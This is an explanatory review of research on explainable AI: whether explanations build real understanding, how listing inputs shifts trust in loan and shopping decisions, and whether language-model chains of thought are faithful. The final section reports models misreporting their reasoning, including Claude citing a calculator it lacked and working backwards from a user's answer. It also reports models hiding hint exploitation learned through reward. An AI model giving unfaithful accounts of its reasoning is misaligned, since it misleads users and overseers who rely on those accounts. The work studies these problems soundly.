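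Collaris and colleagues also compared each participant's ratings with their scores. The study used three displays of SHAP values. One was an ordinary bar chart, one was a "waterfall plot" that stacked the same bars from the average price to the predicted price, and one was a "force plot" that set the inputs that raised the price against those that lowered it. Each participant saw two of the displays, answered nine questions about each, and then rated how informative it was.

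People had some sense of how well the displays worked for them, since those who rated a display as more informative also tended to get more answers right. In the first experiment, the force plot had both the lowest ratings and the lowest scores. The waterfall plot did no better overall than the bar chart, although it is designed to show how the contributions add up.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. People rated how informative the display seemed, which isn't quite the same as how well they felt they understood the model. They also gave their ratings after answering the questions, so anyone who had struggled had good reason to give a low one. A rating given before the test, as in Chromik and colleagues' study, would better show whether people can predict how well they will do.

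Ratings can rise with scores and still be too high. For example, three people might rate their understanding 5, 6 and 7 out of 7, then get 2, 3 and 4 questions right out of 8. Their ratings put them in the correct order, but all three may think they understand much more than they do.

The regression coefficients imply that a typical participant with a bar chart got about 87% of the basic questions right, such as whether an input was among the three most important, but less than 50% of the questions about positive and negative effects or about combining inputs. Some of the low scores were due to the test itself. One question asked for the smallest set of inputs that would put the price above a certain value, and many people seem to have overlooked the word "minimal". If the researchers had ignored that requirement when scoring, 52% would have been correct.

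Another way to test an explanation is to see whether people make better decisions with it. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalysed two experiments in which 242 people decided on loans or job applications with advice from an AI. Some saw a local explanation of each case, based on the inputs, while others saw a more general, model-centred explanation, such as a rule the model followed. When the AI was right, local explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by 46%.

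This doesn't show that people with local explanations understood the AI better. When the AI is right, the correct decision is to agree with it, so an explanation that persuaded people without helping them understand would produce the same result. Cases where the AI is wrong are a better test of understanding, because people have to find the error.

When the AI was wrong and reported low confidence, the effect of local explanations depended on people's "need for cognition", meaning how much they enjoy thinking hard. People with a low need for cognition copied the AI less often with local explanations than with model-centred ones (about 11% of the time against 28%), while people with a high need for cognition copied it more often (24% against 17%). This result is based on only 133 decisions and has a p value of .041. The percentages are also hard to reconcile with the regression table, which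 implies that one of these groups copied the AI about 80% of the time in the hiring task.

Cau and Spano suggest that people who enjoy thinking may have used the details to convince themselves that the AI's answer was right. That's plausible, but nobody in this analysis rated their own understanding, so we can't tell whether the people who copied a wrong answer felt they understood it.

### People who know that they don't understand

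Not all studies find that people overestimate their understanding. For *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 people about an algorithm that Austria's public employment agency had planned to use to estimate job-seekers' chances of finding work. The participants included job-seekers, car mechanics and employment advisers.

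Participants saw a flowchart of the whole process, with added text, a spoken explanation or buttons to click. The algorithm compared each job-seeker with a standard group of young men with secondary education, added up the effects of the differences, and converted the sum into a percentage. Participants then explained how the algorithm would handle a new case and why it had rated two similar people differently.

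The researchers looked for people who wrongly thought they understood, and found few. One car mechanic said that he had "halfway understood" the explanation but didn't know the formula, which sounds like an accurate assessment. More often, people forgot the explanation, which they couldn't look at again during the tasks, or were unable to apply it.

Schmude and colleagues think such people are probably hard for interviewers to recognise rather than rare. They say someone who wrongly thinks she understands can look just like someone who understands but can't apply what she knows. The interviews may also have corrected some people's overconfidence, since participants had to explain the algorithm aloud to a researcher. Chromik and colleagues' participants became more modest after writing an explanation with a moderator present.

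The kind of explanation may matter even more. The mechanic had seen that there was a formula, so he knew he was missing something. He wouldn't have learned from a list of inputs that a formula existed. If this is right, describing the process can make people feel they understand less, even while they learn more.

Xuan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues that used an algorithm for university admissions. People who could see how the algorithm worked inside did better on tests of understanding but didn't rate their understanding any higher, perhaps because the amount of information overwhelmed them.

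### How often felt and tested understanding diverge

We can't give a percentage for how often people misjudge their understanding, because ratings and test scores have no common unit. Nobody knows what score out of eight should correspond to a rating of 4.75 out of 7. It is easier to ask whether people do best with the explanations they find easiest or most helpful.

How well people feel they understand often doesn't match how well they do when tested. In Xuan and colleagues' study, people found the charts easy but drew conclusions that the charts didn't support. Cau and Spano describe their earlier work, in which people rated counterfactuals as harder to understand but made more accurate decisions with them when the AI was right. Schmude and colleagues mention a study in which people disliked written explanations but did better with them. Sometimes feeling and performance do agree, as in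 Collaris and colleagues' comparison of displays, or in a study by Bove and colleagues in which seeing several counterfactuals improved both test scores and satisfaction.

A plausible reason for this pattern is that people judge their understanding partly by how little effort an explanation takes. They would then overrate what they learn from easy explanations and underrate what they learn from hard ones. A list of four familiar inputs takes almost no effort to read, so we should expect people to overrate what they learn from it. This is a guess, because none of these studies tested people who had only such a list.

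Expertise doesn't seem to protect people much from overestimating how well they understand. When Collaris and colleagues combined their two experiments, people who said they knew more about AI rated the displays as more informative but did slightly worse on the questions. The effect was small and didn't appear in the first experiment alone, so it may not replicate. But Chromik and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists took such charts at face value and missed problems in the data. Schmude and colleagues found that prior knowledge made no noticeable difference to how well participants made sense of the algorithm.

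Time and effort may matter more. The people who worked alone in Chromik and colleagues' study spent less time on the explanations, were more confident and did worse. A refused applicant has more at stake than they did and might read her bank's letter more carefully. But the people in the study changed their minds only when they saw their test results, and she won't get any unless she acts on what she thinks she has learned and applies again.

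## When does input information raise trust, and when does it lower it?

Listing the inputs to a decision tends to raise people's trust when the inputs seem fair and to lower it when they don't. In an experiment about refused loans, Demirdag found that a list of ordinary financial facts made people trust the bank more, while a list that included race and religion made them trust it less. But a bank with a bad lending rule can publish the same fair-looking list as a bank with a good one, and it may gain just as much trust.

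### Trust, satisfaction and reliance

*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) defines trust as "perceived confidence in a system's competence", which researchers usually measure by asking for a rating. Satisfaction is also a rating, but of the outcome or of how the company handled it. *Reliance* is behaviour, such as following a system's advice or accepting its refusal of a loan instead of challenging it. Researchers measure reliance much less often; the review's table of measures cites 29 papers for trust and 2 for reliance.

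People have reason to trust a decision-maker more when it is more competent or fairer than they had thought. Satisfaction needs less justification, since a loan applicant can reasonably prefer a polite refusal to a curt one whatever the bank's rule is. Whether she should rely on a system depends on whether it is right in that particular case.

Suppose an AI gives a loan officer yes-or-no advice on 100 applications and is right about 80 of them. She follows the advice in 60 of the 80 cases where it is right and rejects it in 10 of the 20 where it is wrong, so she makes 70 correct decisions. Seeing an explanation then leads her to follow the advice in ten more cases. This same increase in reliance raises her total to 80 if the AI is right in all ten cases and lowers it to 60 if it is wrong in all ten.

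### Fair and unfair inputs

In the fairness study, Demirdag asked 1,203 people on Mechanical Turk to imagine that a bank agent or an algorithm had refused them a loan. Some read that the bank used "a blind procedure", and others that its procedure "could be biased". Some people in each group also saw a list of inputs. The list for the blind procedure had the four financial inputs from the earlier loan experiment, and the list for the possibly biased one had gender, race, age and religion.

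The list raised people's trust and made them more willing to use the bank again when the procedure was blind. When the procedure was possibly biased, the list lowered both and made people more dissatisfied and more convinced that the bank was biased. The pattern was similar for agents and algorithms.

The list increased felt understanding more for the fair procedure than for the unfair one, but it seems to have increased it for both. If so, people who read the unfair list felt that they understood the refusal better but trusted the bank less. This is a problem for the idea that felt understanding generally leads to trust. Learning that her religion counted may make an applicant feel that she understands the refusal better, and the same information may lower her trust in the bank.

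Demirdag's design can't separate the fairness of the procedure from the content of the list, because the two lists had no inputs in common. People who saw the unfair list also learned that the bank had actually used race, which was worse than the warning had suggested, so it was sensible of them to trust the bank less. Their reaction also makes it unlikely that people respond to a list merely because it looks like a reason.

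In the earlier loan experiment, the list of inputs raised satisfaction by about a point, but in the fairness study, the same four inputs made no difference to how dissatisfied people were. Perhaps the words "blind procedure" had already reassured everyone. Participants in this study also had to write an explanation of the decision before they rated anything, which may have shown them how little they knew.

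People may judge the fairness of a decision mostly by its inputs, even when they know something about the process. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, compared four styles of explanation for decisions about such things as loans, promotions and car insurance:

- Plus and minus signs showed how each input had counted.
- A list of changes showed what would have altered the outcome.
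- A short description introduced a similar past customer.
- Statistics showed how people of the same age, sex and so on had fared.

In an online study with 325 people in the UK, each person saw only one of these styles, or no explanation, for a series of decisions. The style made little difference. It affected whether people thought the inputs were appropriate and, for loans only, whether they thought the process was fair, though the effect on fairness was barely significant (p = .046). The reported tests compare the four styles only with one another, so they don't show whether any style was better than no explanation.

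Binns and colleagues suggest that strong views about the inputs could explain this. Every participant read the same facts about each applicant, whatever the style of explanation, and many people have firm opinions about whether an insurer should consider someone's age. If they are right, most people could judge the decision's fairness from the inputs alone, and extra information about the process rarely changed their judgment.

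Participants who agreed more strongly with "I understand the process by which the decision was made" also tended to rate the process as fairer (correlation of 0.40), but this may be because people who approve of a decision more readily feel that they understand it.

### Music playlists

A list of inputs has less effect on trust when people are already familiar with the algorithm. Demirdag told some of 387 participants what information Spotify had used to choose the songs in a playlist. They trusted the choice about as much as people who weren't told (4.83 against 4.72 out of 7, p = .331), but were slightly more satisfied with it (4.81 against 4.58, p = .047). Demirdag thinks trust didn't rise because 84.8% of the participants used Spotify and presumably trusted it already.

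Demirdag also compared light and heavy users using a floodlight analysis. This method estimates an effect at every level of another variable, here weekly hours of use, and identifies where the effect is statistically significant. The effect on satisfaction was significant only for people who used Spotify between 3.92 and 19.62 hours a week, about 57% of the users in the analysis. Demirdag concludes that "mid-level users benefit from algorithm's input explainability the most" and calls this surprising.

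It would be surprising, but the analysis probably doesn't show it. In the usual version of this method, the effect changes in a straight line with the hours of use, h:

effect = b₁ + b₃h

A straight line can't be highest in the middle. The estimate is most precise near the average number of hours, however, so an effect that was the same for everyone could be significant for average users and not for the rest. The effect counts as significant where

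(b₁ + b₃h)² > t² × Var(b₁ + b₃h)

Here Var is the variance of the estimate, and t is the critical value for significance, about 2 in a study of this size. Both sides are quadratic in h. For the inequality to hold only between two cut-offs, b₃² must be smaller than t² × Var(b₃), which means the difference between light and heavy users is not significant. So unless Demirdag fitted a curve, the pattern is what we would expect if the list had a small effect that didn't depend on use. The cut-offs also moved to 7.07 and 17.63 hours when the analysis included nearly all the participants.

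### Trust without information about the process

People can come to trust an algorithm more without learning anything about it. Ostinelli and colleagues found that merely believing an explanation is available can lead people to rely on an algorithm without good grounds. They argue that access makes people feel empowered, which gives them an illusory sense of understanding. The effect depends partly on whether people think the explanation would help them use the algorithm more effectively.

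The availability of an explanation can be a good reason to trust an algorithm, though. A company that lets anyone read how its algorithm works also lets journalists and competitors read it, which a company with something to hide would probably avoid. A customer who never opens the explanation could therefore reasonably trust the algorithm a little more, but she would be wrong to think she understood it.

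People's trust in a system may depend more on who made it than on how it works. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) describes a project in Vienna that built a tool to show people their carbon footprints. Detailed breakdowns of the calculation did little to change participants' views. They trusted the tool largely because they believed researchers had made it rather than a company seeking profit.

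A system can also gain trust by citing other people's approval. *Tailoring explanations in conversational recommendations* reports three experiments with 1,429 people in which a system recommended products such as cameras and headphones, citing either expert opinion or general consensus. These explanations increased people's trust and made the recommendations seem more transparent. But the claim that experts like a camera can be true even if the system chose the camera for another reason.

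Stating a purpose can work in much the same way. Tomaino and colleagues ran a field experiment with an online shopping platform that blocked purchases when its algorithm estimated that the buyer didn't have enough money in her account. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the sample contained 16,399 blocked purchases, worth about $164 on average. In every seventh case, the platform added to its standard message that it blocks such purchases "to ensure the financial well-being of our customers".

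Customers who read this sentence were 7.4% less likely to contact customer support. When they did, their inquiries took almost two hours less to resolve on average. Every customer in the comparison group contacted support, which is odd and may be partly due to how the platform recorded contacts. Still, the experiment measured what customers did after a real refusal, which most studies of explanations don't.

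The added sentence left out information that many customers would have wanted. It didn't mention their account balance or that the platform might let "elite" customers go ahead without enough money because it expected them to top up their accounts. A customer who knew about this exception might have found the block less fair.

In one summary of this research, Tomaino and colleagues write that people find purpose explanations fair even when the algorithm uses an unfair mechanism. The experiments described by INSEAD Knowledge don't support a claim this strong, since none of them seems to have paired a fair purpose with a mechanism known to be unfair. In their fuller abstract, Tomaino and colleagues claim only that an algorithm with a fair goal *may* have an unfair mechanism. This is still concerning, because a customer who hears only about the goal can't tell whether the mechanism is fair.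 They recommend that regulators teach consumers about the possible gap between an algorithm's goal and its mechanism.

People can be more satisfied with an explanation that reveals a bad purpose than with no explanation. In one of the online experiments, the researchers gave participants a surprise set of extra questions. Participants who read that the researchers had singled them out for additional unpaid work were more satisfied than those who read no explanation. In Demirdag's fairness study, by contrast, unfair inputs made people more dissatisfied. People may be more forgiving when little is at stake, and a few minutes of unpaid work is a much smaller wrong than losing a loan because of one's race.

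### Explanations that help people do better next time

Refused customers seem to respond especially well when they learn what they could change. This is the main finding of *Post hoc explanations improve consumer responses to algorithmic decisions* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025), as summarised in the blog post *Explain Algorithms to Affected Individuals* (2025). Explanations with concrete, feasible steps towards a better outcome were particularly good at preserving people's attitudes to the decision and the company. Such explanations are a form of counterfactual.

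Binns and colleagues found something similar in a separate study where people could compare explanations. The 65 participants read about an applicant whom four lenders or insurers had turned down, each with a different style of explanation. They consistently thought the process less fair when the explanation described a similar past customer than when it listed changes that would have helped. One person in the interviews approved of a bank that refused a loan but told the applicant he would have got it with a higher income or a smaller request: "reject him, but give him alternatives".

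Tomaino and colleagues' experiments suggest that this advantage depends on having another chance. Participants who failed a test of visual perception and could retake it were more satisfied if they were told where they went wrong than if they were told only a general purpose. Without a second chance, participants were equally satisfied with either explanation.

Most people who are refused a loan can apply again somewhere, so they are more like the participants who had a second chance, and a purpose explanation would serve them badly. In a later abstract, Tomaino and colleagues describe purpose explanations as a way to satisfy customers without revealing information that might help them reverse a refusal. To the customer, that information may be the most valuable part of an explanation.

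### Do explanations help people rely on the right decisions?

Across studies, explanations and trust are only weakly related. Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.22 in the model that allows for differences between studies). Squared, this means differences in explainability account for roughly 4% of the variation in trust. The estimate covers very different systems and explanations, and it can't show whether people trusted the systems that deserved it. Two thirds of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires.

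*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) compared people's ratings with what they did when an AI advised them. Those who trusted the AI more were more likely to switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, but also less likely to keep their own right answer when the AI was wrong. The explanations increased overreliance, meaning people followed more bad advice, and higher felt understanding and trust seemed to account for part of the increase. The links between ratings and behavior are correlations, so some people may simply be more inclined to agree with computers and to rate them highly.

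Explanations may prevent overreliance mainly when people could have decided well without the AI. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) gave 200 people decisions ranging from easy to very difficult. Explanations of how the inputs had affected the AI's answer reduced overreliance when the decisions were easy. The benefit shrank as the decisions got harder, and on the hardest ones the explanations may have increased overreliance. This makes sense, because people need some idea of the right answer to notice that an explanation supports a wrong one.

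A refused loan applicant knows whether she missed a payment last March, so she can easily catch a mistake in the bank's record, but she has much less idea whether people with her debts and income usually repay their loans.

An experiment published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority found the same contrast. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 adults to judge five decisions by a simple lending algorithm and to accept or challenge each one, and paid them for correct answers. Two decisions were correct. In another, the algorithm had used wrong data about the applicant. In the other two, it had relied too heavily on one input or ignored relevant ones, such as an income of £280,000.

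Everyone saw the applicant's details and one of four explanations. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, where each item came from and the average for past applicants, but not which items the algorithm had used or how. The second showed only the inputs the algorithm used, with their importance and direction. The third combined parts of the first two, and the fourth added the exact decision rule. The table gives approximate percentages calculated from the reported differences.

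| Explanation | Average share of the five decisions judged correctly | Challenged wrong data | Challenged overreliance on one input | Challenged ignored inputs | Confident in challenging decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available data | 82% | 92% | 77% | 51% | 72% |
| Influence of inputs | 79% | 94% | 71% | 40% | 78% |
| Combination | 78% | 94% | 71% | 36% | 76% |
| Combination and rule | 75% | 92% | 59% | 31% | 76% |

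People who saw only the available data made the best judgements overall and were the least confident that they could challenge a wrong decision. About 85% of those who saw the influence of the inputs could identify the most important one, compared with 67% of those who saw only the data, but they were worse at recognising that the algorithm's reasoning was bad.

Belton and colleagues suggest that people who know the rule may check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether the rule is sensible. They also suggest that extra information may make errors harder to spot. The first suggestion fits the results better, because adding the rule did the most damage where the rule itself was at fault.

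People who saw only the data couldn't have known that the algorithm had ignored the £280,000 income. They probably challenged the refusal because denying credit to somebody so rich seemed absurd. Their common sense was right in this case, but it would be less useful against an algorithm that had found a real, surprising pattern.

This list contained much more than the one in Demirdag's experiments, including the averages for past applicants. The study also had no group without an explanation, so it isn't clear whether the list improved people's judgement or only harmed it less than the alternatives did. But the results count against the assumption that people who know more about the process will automatically rely on it more wisely.

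*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measures reliance directly and treats it as "demonstrated trust", which is more convincing evidence of trust than a rating. People relied on an AI more when they saw counterfactuals that gave a range of values than when they saw no explanation, but only if they had full information about the inputs. Counterfactuals with a single value had no significant effect. Greater reliance is an improvement only if the extra advice people follow is good.

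### The commercial case for listing inputs

Listing inputs costs companies little and keeps the algorithm secret, and customers often like it. Demirdag recommends it for these reasons, and Tomaino and colleagues make a similar case for purpose explanations, which they describe as costless. The 7.4% fall in contacts with customer support suggests that companies could save money.

Process explanations can also benefit companies. *Explaining how algorithms work reduces consumers' concerns* (2022) reports four online experiments in which detailed explanations of an algorithm's mechanism made people worry less about data collection, which made them more likely to adopt the technology. Felt understanding accounted for part of the drop in worry. This is almost the reverse of Demirdag's finding, since learning about the process made people feel better about the inputs. A company that can safely explain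 its process may therefore gain little by listing only the inputs.

A list of inputs can raise people's trust without giving them grounds for it. Atf and Lewis borrow a distinction from earlier work on trust. In "trust enforcement", a company presents selected information to make people trust it. In "trust empowerment", it provides all the relevant information and lets people decide how much trust it deserves. A company that lists its inputs because the list makes it look good is closer to enforcement, even if every item is true.

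How much trust a list deserves depends on which companies would publish it. Suppose that half of all banks have a good lending rule. If good and bad banks are equally likely to publish a list of sensible inputs, an applicant who sees one should still think that there is a 50% chance that the bank's rule is good. Now suppose that 90% of the good banks publish such a list but only 30% of the bad ones do, because the others use inputs they would be embarrassed to name. The chance that a bank with a list has a good rule is then

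(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 75%

The commercial argument therefore partly undermines itself. If listing inputs is easy and reveals no secrets, bad banks can do it as easily as good ones, so the list is poor evidence of which kind a bank is. It is better evidence if bad banks would have to lie to produce it and would be caught. The list is then good evidence that a bank doesn't use race, for example, but still weak evidence that it weighs debts sensibly.

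Some of the trust that the list produced in Demirdag's earlier loan experiment may have been reasonable, since participants learned that the imaginary bank considered relevant factors. But the list could have raised trust just as much if the bank's lending rule had been terrible.

How much this matters depends on what people do with their trust. A listener who trusts Spotify too much will hear a few songs she doesn't like, but an applicant who trusts her bank too much may accept a refusal she could have overturned, and the bank may count the lack of a challenge as a success. The field experiment by Tomaino and colleagues is somewhat reassuring, because customers who read the purpose completed their purchases as often as the others did, although fewer of them contacted support. For similar reassurance, a bank would have to find out whether its lists had stopped people from challenging wrong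 refusals.

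## When a language model gives its reasons, do users learn how it reached its answer?

When a language model gives its reasons, users usually learn less about how it reached its answer than the text suggests. The reasons may leave out information that changed the answer, or describe steps the model never took. Users also struggle to tell which of the written steps affected the answer.

Suppose the bank replaces its points formula with a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model could explain a refusal by writing that the applicant's debts were too high for her income and that her assets weren't large enough to make up for them. Demirdag's participants had to imagine how the bank weighed its four inputs. This applicant can read an account of the weighing, so she has more reason to feel that she understands the process, but the account may be false.

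A language model can write its reasons after the answer, when the user asks for them, or before it, in what researchers call a *chain of thought*. A model produces text one piece at a time, and what it has already written can affect what it writes next. A chain of thought can therefore help produce the answer, but reasons written afterwards can't. Even so, a chain of thought isn't necessarily a faithful explanation. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, asks whether the written steps led to the answer or are a plausible argument for a conclusion the model had already reached.

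Many users never see the chain of thought itself. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) note in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary instead. The summary may leave out parts of the chain of thought, which may itself leave out parts of how the model reached its answer.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared an explanation given by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, with what happened inside the model. They built a more interpretable replacement for it out of "features", which become active for recognisable patterns such as "this number ends in 9", and traced which features affected which others. They then changed features in the original model to see whether its output changed as the tracing predicted.

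The researchers asked for 36 + 59 in one word, and Claude answered "95". Two pathways had worked in parallel:

- One estimated the rough size of the sum. It combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92".
- The other found the last digit. It combined a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get "ends in 5".

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, in which you add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and add the tens.

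This explanation is partly right, because Claude did use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. It also justifies the answer, since anyone can follow it to check that 95 is correct. But it describes carrying a 1 instead of the rough estimate Claude used. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add in a different way.

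One of the researchers' checks supports the idea that the last-digit pathway affects Claude's answers. Claude had to complete the publication year of a journal article, which involved adding the volume number, 36, to 1959. When they replaced the feature for "6 plus 9" with one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced three chains of thought, and only one was faithful. In that one, Claude needed the square root of 0.64 and found it, as it wrote, by working out the square root of 64. In the second, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly, and wrote that it had used a calculator, although it didn't have one. The researchers saw no sign of a calculation, but their method could have missed one.

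The third chain of thought involved the same cosine, but this time the user said he had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so Claude worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8. A reader would think Claude had calculated the cosine first and used it to get the answer. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Claude's working changed to match it. In the square-root problem, Claude got 8 for the square root of 64 whatever the user suggested.

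These are hand-picked examples from one older model. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they saw only a small part of the mechanism. The examples show that a fluent account of a process can be wrong, but not how often this happens.

### Planting a hint

Other researchers have planted hints to estimate how often a model's chain of thought mentions what influenced its answer. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a Stanford professor's opinion that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

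The hint is an input, so these tests mostly check whether the written reasoning is a complete input explanation. A model could pass by mentioning the professor and still misdescribe everything else it did to reach its answer.

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models acknowledge the hints that influence their answers. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time in that test, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

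Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which their developers publish for others to run. The 498 questions covered academic subjects, including graduate-level science. Five kinds of written hint changed 10,276 answers, and Young used two methods to measure whether the models acknowledged the hints. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second searched for phrases such as "the professor believes", and a panel of three other models judged the unclear cases.

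| Model | Acknowledged the hint, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | According to the phrase search and panel | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | +7.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | +9.8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | −9.1 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3% | 96.0% | +20.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | +20.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1% | 91.2% | +18.1 |
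| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | +30.6 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8% | 75.1% | +12.3 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9% | 67.4% | +6.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9% | 80.2% | +23.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% | +10.2 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | −2.6 |

The overall rates were 69.7% and 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, also had a much higher rate in Young's version than in Chen and colleagues' (74.8% against 39%), so the overall rates don't show that newer models disclose their reasons more often than the ones Chen and colleagues tested. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and DeepSeek may have updated the model.

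The two methods disagreed most about the professor's opinion. The share of chains of thought that acknowledged it was 97.3% by the phrase search and panel, but 53.9% when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. A model might mention the professor but argue for the same answer on other grounds, without saying that the professor's opinion influenced it. The reader then knows the input but not how much it counted, like an applicant with the bank's list. Some of the gap may be disagreement between judges, though, since Claude Sonnet 4 gave the higher figure for hints hidden in formatting tags (69.9% against 60.4%).

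People who read only the final answer would learn much less. A simple keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. But the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, so many final answers may have contained few reasons of any kind.

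Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, used subtler hints. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as whether a county board should vote to resettle Afghan refugees, along with information about the user's leanings. Sometimes this was a plain summary, and sometimes it was raw material such as emails or browsing history. It arrived either in the user's message or from a software tool. The researchers then calculated how often a model followed the user's preference without recording a decision to do so:

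unrecorded share = share of answers that followed the preference × (1 − share of those that recorded the decision)

For example, if half of the answers followed the preference and 60% of those recorded the decision, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) would have followed the preference without recording the decision.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the information came from a tool than when it came from a user message, and less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. The unrecorded share was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tools. This would matter for the bank, since a language model that assesses loans would probably get most of its information from files and databases.

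Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source. This instruction narrowed the gap between tools and user messages for seven models and widened it for four. For four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because more decisions went unrecorded when the information came from the user, so the smaller gap was not much of an improvement.

However, some answers may have matched the user's preference by chance. Each preference had only two sides, and only 43% to 58% of answers followed it. The researchers included only cases in which the model took no firm position without the information, which reduces this risk. But the model could still take a position on another attempt and match the user's preference by chance, in which case its chain of thought would correctly omit the preference.

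### How people read written reasoning

Even a faithful chain of thought is of little use to people who can't follow it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested 80 graduates on chains of thought about simple maths problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence. They counted the later sentence as dependent on the deleted one if its meaning changed. Participants saw four earlier sentences and had to pick the only one that the later sentence depended on.

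Participants answered an average of 29.0% of the 50 questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%, and nobody got half of them right. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was right only 40% of the time. Participants did better on text from DeepSeek-R1 (37.8%) than on text from Qwen3 (20.9%), where they scored below chance.

How well participants expected to do on the test didn't predict their scores (correlation of −0.09). This is only weak evidence of a gap between felt and tested understanding, because there was little difference in skill for confidence to predict. Luck alone would give scores on such a test a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, and the actual figure was 8.6.

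The test is also a strange measure of whether people understand how a model solved a problem. In one example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and participants had to pick the sentence that led to "Each sprint is 60 meters." One option restated the problem, including the 60 metres, but the correct option was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The restatement presumably made no difference because the model could still read the original question. Someone could easily get this wrong and still know that the model multiplied 3 × 3 × 60 to get 540 metres.

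Palod and colleagues come closest to testing whether people mistake a model's reasons for an account of how it reached its answer. They gave five groups of 25 high-school graduates hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct, then said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached it.

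| What people saw besides the answer | Said it helped them understand how the AI reached its answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (no rating) | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The chain of thought | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of it | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for the answer | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

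After DeepSeek-R1 had answered, a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments for the answer. So people were most likely to feel that they understood how the AI reached its answer when they read an explanation by a model that hadn't produced that answer, and least likely when they read DeepSeek-R1's actual chain of thought.

This result is similar to Demirdag's finding, though not the same. People who saw no explanation gave no rating, so we don't know how much the arguments increased people's feeling of understanding. Participants may also have thought the question was about how anyone would reach the answer, which good arguments do help explain. Nobody tested what participants had learned about DeepSeek-R1.

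Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought persuade people whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures only partly support this, since people accepted wrong answers about equally often with a chain of thought (54.0%) and without one (54.2%). Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of less than about 14 points, including the apparent benefit of arguments on both sides, could easily be due to chance.

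People accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the chain of thought helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful. They judged answers less accurately when they found it helpful (55.8% against 66.7%). But they rated helpfulness after deciding whether the answer was correct, and someone who has just rejected an answer is unlikely to rate its explanation as helpful.

The low ratings for real chains of thought may reflect how tiring they are to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought were rated the least interpretable of four kinds of text and took the most mental effort. Making such text easier to use doesn't necessarily make readers better at using it. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that people rated reasoning designed for users as more useful and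 easier to use than standard reasoning, but they were not significantly better at judging answers or more likely to correct them.

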